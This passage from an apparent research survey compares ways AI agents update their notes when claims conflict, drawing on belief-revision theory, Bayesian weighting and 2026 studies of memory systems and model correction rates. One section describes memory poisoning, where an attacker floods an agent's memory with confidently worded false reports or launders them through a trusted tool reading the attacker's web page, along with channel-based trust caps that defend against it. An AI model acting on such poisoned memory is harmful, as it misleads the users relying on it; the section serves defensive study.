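Qin and Lu also tested whether a model detects conflicting claims in its notes. Two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to show which was newer or more trustworthy. A four-billion-parameter model detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases when it read a plain store that kept both reports. It could not have done so under last-write-wins, because it would have seen only one location, stated with confidence and right half the time.

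After a later check established the true location, the model using the plain store answered correctly only 57.1% of the time, because the two original conflicting reports were still in the store. The researchers' own memory, which marked the conflict as open when the second report arrived and as settled after the check, reached 97.9%. Appending therefore makes a contradiction visible, as its defenders claim, but the system still needs a way to resolve it.

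Leaving every claim in place leads to more errors as changes accumulate. In another test with no false reports, objects moved up to eight times. A model that read the stored messages gave the right location every time after one move, but only 25.0% of the time after eight. Labelling the messages with their order of arrival raised this to 64.3%, and a memory that updated the current location after each message stayed at 100%. These results resemble those of the interference studies that support overwriting. *ExComm* may avoid most of this problem because its agents work on a single question and then stop, whereas a personal assistant might keep unresolved suggestions for months.

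Ordinary memory tests can also miss what a soft update preserves. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) gives the example of an unconfirmed claim that someone has been promoted. A system may give the same answer about the person's current position whether it discards the claim or retains it until someone verifies it. A test or training method that scores only the answer would treat the two choices as equal, even though discarding the claim loses evidence that might matter later.

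### What a model loses when it rewrites its notes

Some systems have a model rewrite the whole notes file whenever something changes, which risks losing unrelated entries. Zhang and colleagues call the extreme case of this loss *context collapse*. They observed it in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

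ACE avoids this by having the model write only the new items, which ordinary software then merges into the list. Without this feature, ACE completed 67.3% of AppWorld tasks, down from 76.2%. An agent without ACE completed 63.7%, so adding items in small steps accounted for about 70% of the benefit. ACE is not strictly append-only, because the software merges near-duplicates and can remove items when the list grows too long.

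Repeated rewriting can also erase corrections. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing agents with two kinds of memory. One agent rewrote a compact memory at every step, while the other added an entry at every step and could not change earlier ones. In one task, both tried a "clear" command that the browser did not support and recorded the resulting error message. The first agent dropped the message in its next rewrite and then issued the same command repeatedly. The second agent did not try it again.

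When agents rewrote their memory, only 25.6% of runs still had the browser's feedback in memory after two steps, and only 0.8% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the append-only agents. They repeated it six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the append-only agents.

| Model and memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
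| Qwen 3.5 9B, rewritten | 32.8% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, rewritten, better training examples | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, append-only | 36.9% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, rewritten | 46.8% ± 3.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, append-only | 48.8% ± 1.4 |

Appending gave the smaller model a clear advantage, but most of that advantage disappeared when Savadikar and colleagues gave the rewriting agent training examples that penalised lost information. With the larger model, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. They conclude that a model can learn to preserve facts through repeated rewrites, but that this is hard to learn when the only feedback is whether the task succeeded. By step 30, appending used about 7,400 tokens per prompt, compared with 4,000 for the rewritten memory and 90,000 for the full history.

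A mistake can also return after a model has fixed it. *KEEPER* (2026) follows an agent whose notes placed it in a bathroom when it was in a kitchen. The model corrected the location after an observation, but the location became wrong again in later updates, although the agent had not moved. This single run doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

These studies are strong evidence against letting a model regenerate all its notes, but not for choosing soft updates over a hard update to one entry, which would also leave the rest of the file intact. The browser's error messages were also reliable, so the append-only agents benefited from remembering corrections and had no need to doubt them.

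### Keeping refuted beliefs on record

*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) uses both methods in one system. A coding agent tries to improve the program that surrounds a fixed language model, making one change per round. It keeps a document of beliefs about what will help. Each belief includes a claim, the conditions under which it holds, a confidence between 0 and 1, the evidence for and against it, and a status of hypothesis, confirmed or refuted. Before testing a change, the agent predicts which tasks will improve. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the result and revises, merges or removes the relevant beliefs.

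Those edits are hard updates. But the agent also adds a record to a separate history that it can't edit, so that history still contains any belief it removes from the main document. It can also leave a refuted belief in the main document with its new status. In one run, the agent had suspected that the model failed some tasks because it couldn't easily compare earlier versions of its files. A test of that idea changed nothing useful, so the agent lowered its confidence to 0.26 and marked the belief as refuted. Keeping the belief there stopped the agent from proposing the same idea again, so an old claim can be worth keeping even when the correction is right.

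The agent also examines a test result before accepting it as a correction. In another round, the score changed, but the logs contained no sign that the new code had run. The agent declared the test void and left the belief unchanged, whereas an agent that accepted every result would have learned something false.

One of the agent's changes tested overwriting answers. While working on GAIA questions, it added a final step in which the model summarised its evidence and answered again, with the second answer always replacing the first. This fixed five tasks but broke four correct ones. The agent then allowed a replacement only when the first answer was missing or a placeholder. With that rule, five more tasks passed and none broke, raising the success rate on the 40 training tasks from 45.0% to 57.5%. Results on some of these tasks vary between runs, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the first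 version lost tasks because it replaced correct answers without checking them.

On new tasks from all five benchmarks, the full method scored 2.2 to 15.2 percentage points higher than the same method without the belief document. Chen and colleagues ran each method once per benchmark. They also removed the whole document, so the results don't show how much the permanent history contributed. In a smaller test, they let the agent keep free-form notes instead. Average scores over three runs were 43.0% with no notes, 42.7% with free-form notes and 46.7% with the full method, but scores within each method varied by 7 to 13 points, too much to rank the methods.

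One program the agent produced also shows the drawback of never discarding anything. The program, built for AppWorld, put all of its working notes into every prompt, with no limit on length. This worked with the model it was designed for. When the researchers substituted a wordier model at its highest effort setting, the notes overflowed the available space and the program returned nothing on 99 of 372 tasks. Its success rate was 51.6%, compared with 68.5% for a rival program that kept only the 16 most recent exchanges.

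## The case for keeping both claims and weighing their sources

A hard update accepts every correction and a soft update hedges every correction, regardless of who sent it. In a *reliability-weighted update*, the agent stores both claims with their sources and believes each one according to how reliable its source is. The agent would side with a calculator over a remembered total, and with a staff directory over a passing remark, but it would keep the claim it disbelieved in case later evidence favoured it. The idea is older than language models and the arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to know how reliable each source is.

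### Roots in belief revision and truth maintenance

In AGM theory, new information has priority only when it arrives. Almeida and Casals point out that a new sentence overrides even firmly held beliefs but loses this privilege once the agent has accepted it, and that nothing in the belief set shows where a belief came from. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, allowed the agent to refuse new information. Their method drops the success postulate and keeps as much of the rest of the theory as it can. It starts from a set of credible sentences and an ordinary AGM revision, K * α:

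K ∘ α = K * α, if α is credible

K ∘ α = K, otherwise

The agent therefore either accepts α or keeps its existing beliefs unchanged, a condition called *relative success*. It can decide what is credible by protecting some core beliefs and rejecting any sentence that contradicts them. In the earlier example, Agent A might treat "96 is divisible by both 6 and 8" as a core belief. It would then reject the checker's wrong ruling that the largest such number is 72.

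This blocks some wrong corrections but doesn't weigh sources. Credibility is assigned to the sentence, so a claim gets the same treatment whether it comes from a careful user or an unreliable checker. Acceptance is also all or nothing. Aravanis and Koutras relax this for changes in the world, with the example of a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, their operator can accept a weaker version of the instruction, in which the robot only moves the cup. But a correction that the agent rejects outright doesn't change its beliefs, so the agent will reject identical corrections too, and evidence can't build up.

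Truth maintenance systems record the reasons for each belief. Jon Doyle's 1979 system gives each belief a list of justifications and marks it IN if the agent currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. When two accepted beliefs clash, the system follows their justifications back to the assumptions responsible and withdraws one of those, instead of automatically undoing its latest assumption. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it, so it can hold incompatible views side by side. *An Assumption-Based TMS* compares such records to a cache, because the reasoner never has to repeat an inference.

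If a system like de Kleer's received the checker's wrong ruling, it would record that the number is 96 and its digits add up to 15 if Agent A's search was complete, and that the number is 72 and its digits add up to 9 if the checker's search was complete. It would also record that the two searches can't both have been complete. If someone later showed that the checker had stopped too soon, the system could return to 96 and 15 at once. Until then, it couldn't favor one assumption over the other, because each belief in it either has support or doesn't. It would need probabilities to favor one to some degree.

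### Weighing a correction with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the degree to which a correction should change a belief. In its odds form, the agent multiplies its odds by a ratio that compares how likely the correction was under each claim:

odds after = odds before × P(correction if the old claim is right) / P(correction if the new claim is right)

Suppose an agent holds a claim at odds of 9:1, a probability of 90%, and a corrector backs the only alternative. The corrector picks the right value 80% of the time, so it would back the alternative 20% of the time if the old claim were right and 80% of the time if the alternative were right. The agent therefore multiplies its odds by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

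| | Odds, old to new | Probability of the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 9:1 | 90% |
| After one correction of reliability 0.8 | 9:4 | 69% |
| After a second, independent one | 9:16 | 36% |

The agent should still act on the old claim after one correction, though with much less confidence, and switch after two. Overwriting would have made it switch after the first. A soft update would have kept both values but left the model to determine their weights.

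The calculation assumes that only two values are possible. If the corrector's mistakes were spread evenly over ten wrong values, it would give this particular one 2% of the time when the old claim was right. The ratio would be 0.02/0.8, and a single correction would move the odds from 9:1 to 9:40. A corrector that names a specific value can therefore deserve more weight than its accuracy alone would justify, but only if its mistakes are spread over many values. In the example with multiples of 24, the mistakes probably cluster on 72, because anyone who stops the search one step early writes down that number.

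A hard update is the limiting case, in which the agent treats a correction as certain. With a reliability of 1, the agent multiplies the odds on the old claim by 0/1, so they fall to zero. If ten sources of reliability 0.99 later confirm the old claim, the agent multiplies those odds by 99 ten times, and they remain zero. A last-write-wins memory can still change, but only because it treats the next statement as certain too and gives no weight to earlier statements.

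Corrections count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If the checker sends the same ruling twice, the repeat would arrive whichever claim is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 9:4. A system that counts it as new evidence reaches 9:16 and rejects a claim that is still probably right. Partly dependent corrections fall in between. Suppose two checkers are each right 80% of the time, but when one errs, the other makes the same error half the time. The second would then agree with a wrong first ruling in 50% of cases and with a right one in 87.5%. This moves the odds only to 9:7, so the old claim is still more likely. Copies of one language model do share errors, as the four agents in the *ExComm* measurements sometimes did.

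To avoid double counting, a system has to know where each claim started. Researchers who merge databases have methods for detecting when one source has copied another. But Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) note in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that these methods analyse all the claims together, while a shared memory in use must decide on each new claim when it arrives. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a method from scholars of Islamic tradition, who graded the people who had passed on a saying. It proposes keeping a register of graded transmitters and trusting each chain only as much as its lowest-graded member, unless other chains corroborate the claim.

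### When weighing beats keeping the newest claim

Pranav Singh's *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) provides the most informative test of reliability weighting. It describes a memory system called Nous, which stores a probability for every value it has received for each attribute of a person or thing. Its entry for someone's employer might give Sarvam AI 87%, Google 8% and "unknown" 5%. When a new statement arrives, Nous updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule and logs the old and new probabilities, the time and the supporting text.

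Singh first tested Nous on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them. On 385 questions from three of the conversations, Nous did no better than a version of itself that followed last-write-wins. A grading model marked 69.6% of the full system's answers right, compared with 72.5% for last-write-wins. On word overlap with the reference answer, a stricter measure, the scores were 36.8 and 36.3. Most LoCoMo questions concern facts that someone states once or that don't switch back and forth, so the newest value is usually right. Keeping old values still helped because some questions ask for several values, such as what a person has painted over the years. When Singh stopped Nous from listing every value it had seen for an attribute, the graded score fell to 66.6%.

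Nous had also been treating every statement as equally reliable. When reliability is fixed, beliefs updated by Bayes' rule drift towards whatever is repeated or recent. In a small simulation of contradictory reports, this version scored 67.1% and last-write-wins scored 73.5%. When Singh supplied each report's true reliability, Nous scored 100% and last-write-wins scored 74.3%.

Singh then had a language model estimate reliability from wording. Phrases such as "maybe" and "if I recall" lowered the estimate, and "confirmed" or "actually" raised it. The average estimate was 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones. The test had 60 short scenarios in which a fact changed or people disagreed about it, each followed by a question about the current value. One competing system was a capable model that read all the statements in order.

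| Type of scenario | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Model reading everything | Nous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stays the same, with some false reports | 42% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Reliable and unreliable claims disagree | 25% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Fact changes cleanly | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact has only just changed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average of these four** | **67%** | **46%** | **90%** | **100%** |
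| False claims worded confidently, true ones hedged | 42% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

Nous gained nothing over last-write-wins when facts simply changed and a great deal when some of the statements were wrong. Its lead over the model that read everything is less secure. The percentages fit twelve scenarios of each type, which would make the gap between 100% and 90% five scenarios out of 48. That competitor resembles a soft update without the hedge, since it saw the old and new claims together and had to choose. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping all the statements, and a smaller part from calculating with them. (Nous is cheaper to consult, however, because a model that reads everything has more to read as the memory grows.)

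The last row shows that Nous depends on confident statements tending to be true. Singh designed the other four types to meet this condition and included the fifth as a check, expecting Nous to fail it. The fifth type may be common when language models are the correctors, since the models in Chattaraj and Raj's interference study seldom showed doubt when they were wrong. If a checking model worded its wrong corrections as firmly as its right ones, both would receive a reliability near 0.95.

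Nous's formula can also treat a hedged statement, such as "I think she's at Google," as evidence against what it says. The formula assigns the estimated reliability to the stated value and divides the remainder among the other values. In the entry with Google at 8%, a confident statement that the person works there, with a reliability of 0.95, raises the probability to 77%. A hedged statement, with a reliability of 0.23, lowers it to 5%, because 0.23 is less than the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among three values. This would help in Singh's scenarios, where hedged statements were usually false, but in ordinary conversation people hedge many things that are true. Singh names a test on real dialogue as the most urgent next step.

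### Capping trust by where a claim came from

Anyone who controls a text can make it sound confident. Singh wrote false statements in an official tone, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the model gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Nous therefore has a second rule that sets each claim's reliability to the lower of two numbers, one for the channel it arrived through and one for its wording. Confident wording can no longer raise a claim's reliability above the limit for its channel.

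In a simulation, four trusted reports established a belief. An attacker then added false reports through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2, which might suit text scraped from the web. The table shows how often the false value won.

| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of all reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
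| Trust from wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protection held for any number of reports when the channel's trust was at most 0.5, and failed above about 0.55. The threshold follows from Bayes' rule. With two candidate values, a report of reliability 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1, so fifty have no effect. At 0.55, each report multiplies the odds on the false value by 1.22, and fifty multiply them by about 23,000. Treating the reports as independent is double counting again, because fifty reports from one attacker are a single piece of evidence. A memory system that detected their common origin could count them once, and would be far less sensitive to the exact limit on trust.

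The cap fails when a false claim passes through something the agent trusts. If a trusted tool reads the attacker's web page and repeats its contents, and the memory gives the claim the tool's high ceiling, the attack succeeds 100% of the time. The success rate drops back to 0% if the claim keeps the low ceiling of the page it came from. To do this in practice, a system must track untrusted content through every tool and agent that handles it. Singh simulated the effect of this tracking but did not build it, and assigned the trust levels by hand.

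The cap also blocks true corrections from sources with a low ceiling. When Singh sent correct information through a channel capped at 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% in scenarios with few conflicts and 21% in noisy ones. The formula explains at least part of the drop. With two candidate values, a report of reliability 0.3 counts as evidence against the value it names, so each true correction pushes the agent further from the truth. A designer could set the floor at 0.5 for sources that are merely unknown, and their reports would then have no effect. But a forum post that correctly reports a software change would still fail to correct the notes, however many other posts agreed with it.

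Few current memory systems record enough to apply such a cap. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that long-term memory systems often give little help in determining where an entry came from, whether it is still valid or what it later influenced. It recommends storing each entry with its source, time of writing, change history and any conflicts, and assigning different levels of trust to user statements, tool outputs, an agent's own reflections and messages from other agents.

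### Other ways of setting the weights

Three other systems keep the losing claim but decide the winner differently. Jlassi and colleagues' Conflict Resolution Tracer uses a fixed formula with no language model. It averages a claim's recency, the quality of its evidence and its author's record in the subject, and ignores the author's stated confidence. It is the only one of the three that scores the source's track record. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marks each claim as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Simple rules catch mechanical clashes, and a language model judges the remaining conflicts. BeliefMem, described in *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a language model rate how strongly each observation supports a conclusion, and shows the agent every candidate conclusion with its score.

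The tracer averages a claim's scores for recency, evidence and trust. Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. Evidence scores 1.00 for a user's verified statement, 0.85 for a tool's output, 0.75 for a document and 0.30 for another agent's bare assertion. An author with no record gets 0.5 for trust. Suppose the notes hold a day-old claim from a document, a checking agent contradicts it with a bare assertion, and neither author has a record. The old claim scores (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.58, and the new one scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. Since the scores differ by less than 0.05, the tracer keeps the old claim active and stores the new one as pending. If the contradiction had come a day later, the old claim would have scored only 0.50, and the bare assertion would have replaced it. Replacing a claim because of its age makes sense if the fact might have changed in the meantime,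 but not if the question is whether someone recorded it wrongly.

LatticeMind correctly answered 97% of 75 questions from ConflictBank, where pieces of evidence contradict each other. A single model that read all the evidence scored 63%, a majority vote among agents 61% and a debate 45%. However, Zhou and colleagues had replaced the sources' names with "Source A", "Source B" and "Source C", so LatticeMind could not have gained from knowing which source was authoritative. The result therefore supports settling conflicts in a separate step before answering more than it supports weighing sources. That step also takes extra model calls. In a run of 50 questions, accuracy fell from 96% to 84% without LatticeMind's rules and to 82% without the model that judges conflicts.

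A version of LatticeMind for software projects comes closer to weighing sources, because it ranks facts backed by code above human notes and keeps the weaker claim, marked as contested. On questions about a project's history, it scored 81% on where a fact came from and 77% on the order of events, compared with 61% and 38% for the best running summary.

BeliefMem addresses the problem of certainty directly. Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a web service time out, notes that the service has failed, and never tries it again, so it never learns that the fault was temporary. BeliefMem would keep "temporarily overloaded" as a second candidate. Each supporting observation raises a candidate's score p by the rule

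new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

where s is the strength of the observation, and no score can exceed 0.99. Under Bayes' rule, a belief of 0.99 is still open to correction, since four independent corrections of reliability 0.8 would overturn it. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in the memory of an agent playing a household text game, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions.

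Its scores aren't true probabilities, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, and the rule has two weaknesses as a way of weighing corrections. First, it treats repeated observations as independent, so four timeouts of strength 0.7 raise a conclusion's score from zero to the 0.99 limit, even if one brief outage caused them all. Second, when an observation supports a competing conclusion, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25 however weak the new evidence is. A single contradiction can therefore remove most of the score built up over many observations. This is close to a hard update, except that the old conclusion stays visible and can recover.

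### Leaving a conflict open

When the weights are nearly equal, a system can leave the conflict unresolved. Volkov, Li and Luo (2026) tested this option with StateFuse, which keeps a permanent log of claims and retractions from all agents. If one agent records a deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, StateFuse shows both to whoever asks. A separate component may then pick one or abstain, but it can't alter the log. Volkov and colleagues compared three policies on two tests: 282 questions about conflicting facts from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark, and 50 synthetic tasks in which the agent could make a limited number of checks before acting.

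| Policy | Questions: right | Questions: wrong | Tasks after checking: right | Tasks after checking: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the newest claim | 97.5% | 2.5% | 60% | 40% |
| Keep conflicts, always answer | 97.5% | 2.5% | 80% | 20% |
| Keep conflicts, abstain on close ones | 64.9% | 2.1% | 100% | 0% |

On the questions, keeping conflicting claims made no difference, and abstaining did great harm. In whole numbers, the abstaining system declined 93 questions, and it would otherwise have answered 92 of them correctly and one wrongly. Abstaining on these questions is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 92 times as much harm as a right one does good. On the tasks, however, the abstaining system was the only one of the three that never failed.

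The benchmark and the synthetic tasks give opposite results because they differ in two ways. In the benchmark, the right answer usually follows the latest fact, so keeping the newest claim is correct almost by design. In the synthetic tasks, that rule gave the right answer only 40% of the time before any checks. The tests also treat abstention differently. None of the benchmark questions has "unresolved" as its right answer and the system can't look anything up, so every abstention counts as a mistake. In the synthetic tasks, an abstention keeps the question open until a check settles it. The system that kept only the newest claim made just as many checks and still failed 40% of the tasks, presumably because nothing in a memory with a single value indicates that the value needs checking.

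These results favour keeping conflicts visible, but they don't show that doing so requires StateFuse, because a plain list of all the values did equally well on both tests. They also don't show whether weighing sources helps, since the gain on the tasks came from postponing the decision.

StateFuse's retractions also bring back the problem of certainty. An agent can retract a claim by its identification number or by its content, such as "the deadline is 25 March". Retraction by content also covers copies that other agents made, including copies that arrive later. It led to the right value in all 13 test cases, while retraction by number did so in ten. But if a retraction by content is wrong, the log keeps the true claim while the agent treats it as having odds of zero. The memory also suppresses every later report that the deadline is 25 March, and none of the four kinds of entry in the log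 can withdraw a retraction.

Jlassi and colleagues tested the Conflict Resolution Tracer, which can abstain, on 3,456 synthetic cases in which the newest claim was often wrong. Last-write-wins decided 97% of the cases and was right in 59% of those, while the tracer decided 58% and was right in 69%. By abstaining more often, the tracer gave about 580 fewer right answers and 760 fewer wrong ones. StateFuse gave up 92 right answers to avoid one wrong answer on the benchmark, where the newest claim was right 97.5% of the time. On 495 questions with evidence from the web, the tracer cut the number of times a wrong claim displaced an available right one from 54 to 4, but it settled only 21% of the questions, compared with 89% for last-write-wins. Its recency and trust scores were the same for every claim in that test, so only the evidence could distinguish them, and most conflicts ended in a tie.

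## How models weigh a correction against their own earlier answer

A soft update leaves the choice between two claims to the model, so its success depends on how well the model chooses. A model that chooses well has a high *correction rate*, the share of its wrong earlier answers that it fixes when the correction is right, and a low *yield rate*, the share of its correct earlier answers that it gives up when the correction is wrong.

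An agent that overwrites its notes and then trusts them accepts every correction, so it scores 100% on accepting both right and wrong corrections, while an agent that ignores corrections scores 0% on both. Both rates are therefore needed to distinguish a careful model from one that accepts or rejects every correction.

### Stubbornness and oversensitivity in the same model

Language models sometimes defend wrong answers and sometimes abandon right ones as soon as anyone objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain how one model can do both. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and added a response from a fictitious model, which agreed with Gemma,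 disagreed or gave no answer. The prompt also stated the fictitious model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Half of the second prompts showed Gemma's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". A language model has access to an earlier answer only if the prompt contains it, so the "xx" removed the answer completely.

The table shows how often four models changed their answer when the adviser disagreed.

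| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o was also more likely to keep its first answer when it could see it, although it looks like an exception. When the adviser gave no answer, GPT-4o changed its first answer in 35.2% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 0.7% when it was shown.

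The researchers also compared Gemma's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave the two options, with what Bayes' rule recommends. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so the model's confidence should drop 17 points to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered Gemma 3 12B's confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the example, a drop of that size would leave the model about 36% sure, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only about 10% more than it should have, so the model overreacted mainly to disagreement.

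Showing the first answer added a second distortion. Even without advice, seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points. The researchers call this a *choice-supportive bias*, after a similar tendency in people. Gemma still overreacted to disagreement, by a factor of 2.0 once they had subtracted the boost. The model in the example would lose about 34 points to the overreaction, gain 21 from seeing its answer, and end at 67%. It would keep its answer. The same model therefore looks gullible when its first answer is hidden and stubborn when it is visible. (The example applies average effects to a single case, so the exact figures are only illustrative.)

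A model's overreaction to opposing advice and the confidence boost from seeing its own answer can partly cancel out. Under opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B was 30 points underconfident with its answer hidden but only 9 points overconfident with it shown. For Gemma 3 27B, the error was 34 points with the answer hidden and 1 point with it shown. But GPT-4o was still 25 points underconfident with its answer shown, so the boost won't necessarily match a given model's overreaction.

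Gemma also took worthless advice when its answer was hidden. When an adviser that was right only half the time disagreed, Gemma 3 12B had an even chance of switching from an answer it had been 77% confident in. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma reached that even chance at 92% confidence when the adviser was 60% accurate, and at 96% when the adviser was 70% accurate.

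Three further experiments narrowed down the cause of the bias towards a visible answer:

- **Copying.** The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's visible answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and the right one in 8.8%, so it was not simply repeating what it saw.
- **Missing evidence.** They invented cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before, so it also affects a model that has the relevant facts in front of it, as many agents do.
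- **Ownership.** They told Gemma that the first answer came from another model. The bias disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

These experiments count changes of mind without separating good changes from bad ones, so they give neither a correction rate nor a yield rate.

### Measured yield and correction rates

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured both rates for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from February 2026. The test used 100 four-option exam questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts but not on others. After recording the model's first answer, Ni presented the question again with a one-sentence correction, such as "Another participant says the answer is B." Some wrong corrections also included a persuasive false argument, and some right ones included a true explanation.

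Before the correction, Ni showed the model either nothing, its full reasoning and answer as its own previous turn, the same text quoted as another participant's solution, or an answer without reasoning.

| What the model saw first | Yield rate, bare correction | Yield rate, with argument | Correction rate, bare correction | Correction rate, with argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
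| Own reasoning and answer | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| The same text, quoted as someone else's | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| Own answer only | 8.4% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 89.7% |
| Answer only, quoted as someone else's | 10.5% | 40.3% | not reported | not reported |

When the model could see its own earlier reasoning, it almost never adopted a bare wrong claim if that reasoning was correct, and it usually ignored a bare right claim if the reasoning was wrong. Some changes of answer would have happened without a correction. When the model saw neither an earlier answer nor a correction, it fixed 21.4% of its wrong answers by trying again, and this fell to 8.5% when it could see its earlier reasoning. After subtracting such changes, Ni still found that the visible reasoning lowered the correction rate by 40 percentage points, with a plausible range of 15 to 64.

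Right corrections succeeded much more often when they came with an argument. With the model's own reasoning in view, adding a true explanation raised the correction rate from 23.3% to 71.4%, while adding a false argument raised the yield rate from 1.9% to 20.5%. When corrections came with an explanation, showing the reasoning did not reliably lower the correction rate, since the adjusted drop was 7 points and the plausible range included zero. The yield rate for false arguments was about half what it was without the reasoning, but that benefit is also uncertain. Ni had another model check the exam's answer key, and it disputed the key on 11% of the questions it examined. On the questions that passed the check, the protection against false arguments was smaller and no longer statistically reliable.

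Ni's results seem to conflict with the ownership experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, because reasoning protected a right answer equally well when Ni attributed the reasoning to someone else. A likely explanation is that Kumaran and colleagues displayed only the chosen option, while Ni also displayed the reasoning behind it. When Ni quoted only someone else's answer, the model yielded to a false argument 40.3% of the time, no better than when it saw no earlier answer or reasoning. That figure is rough, because about a fifth of the model's responses in this condition ran out of space. A model may give weight to reasoning regardless of who wrote it, but to a bare answer mainly when the answer is its own. This remains a guess, because the two experiments used different models.

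If the guess is right, a note such as "The number is 96" might do little to protect a correct answer, because it contains no working and an agent usually reads it from a file instead of seeing it as its own previous turn. This is a second reason to keep the working in the notes, besides the one from Kwon's experiment with the notebooks and pens.

In one of Ni's controls, filler text of about the same length, with no answer in it, left the yield rate for bare corrections at 24.4%, so neither the extra text nor the accompanying request to reconsider explains the protection. In another, Ni showed the model a worked solution for a wrong option, with no correction, and the model wrongly answered 18.0% of the questions it had previously got right. Faulty reasoning in an agent's notes can therefore cause errors even without a corrector.

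Ni also cites two related studies from 2026. Ni and Zou found that hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority. Huang placed derivations in a model's context and found that a true derivation protected the right answer, while a bare value did not. A wrong derivation made the model less likely to accept an accurate correction.

### Mistakes in a model's own text

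The model was more open to correction when its old answer was quoted as someone else's than when it was presented as its own, with correction rates of 44.8% and 23.3% for bare corrections. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested a more extreme version of this difference, without a corrector, by planting the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply and letting the model continue. In one example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message but ended its turn without comment when it was in its own reply.

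Tsui measures the *blind spot* as the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the mistake is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in its own reply / accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the blind spot, or relative drop in recovery when a mistake is in the model's own reply, averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. The models had the knowledge needed to fix these mistakes but often didn't use it.

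This suggests presenting an agent's old claims as text from outside, but the benefit may be small for mistakes the model has really made. When Tsui showed models errors they had left uncorrected in their own work as external text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The model may lack the knowledge to recognise its natural mistakes, whereas a planted mistake can be one it would never make and easily recognises.

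Models that reason at length before answering had almost no blind spot. Qwen3-14B scored 11.7% on the benchmark with its thinking mode off and 84.3% with it on. With thinking off, adding the word "Wait" after the mistake raised the score to 86.8%. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since people almost never correct themselves in ordinary chat examples. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

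Ni switched off Qwen3.5's thinking mode and asked for a few sentences of reasoning instead, so the correction rate of 23.3% might be higher with thinking on. But longer reasoning doesn't always help, since the reasoning model o1-preview favored its visible answers about as strongly as the Gemma models did. The type of question may matter, because a model can redo a sum but can't work out a small town's latitude if it doesn't remember it.

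### Corrections that arrive during a task

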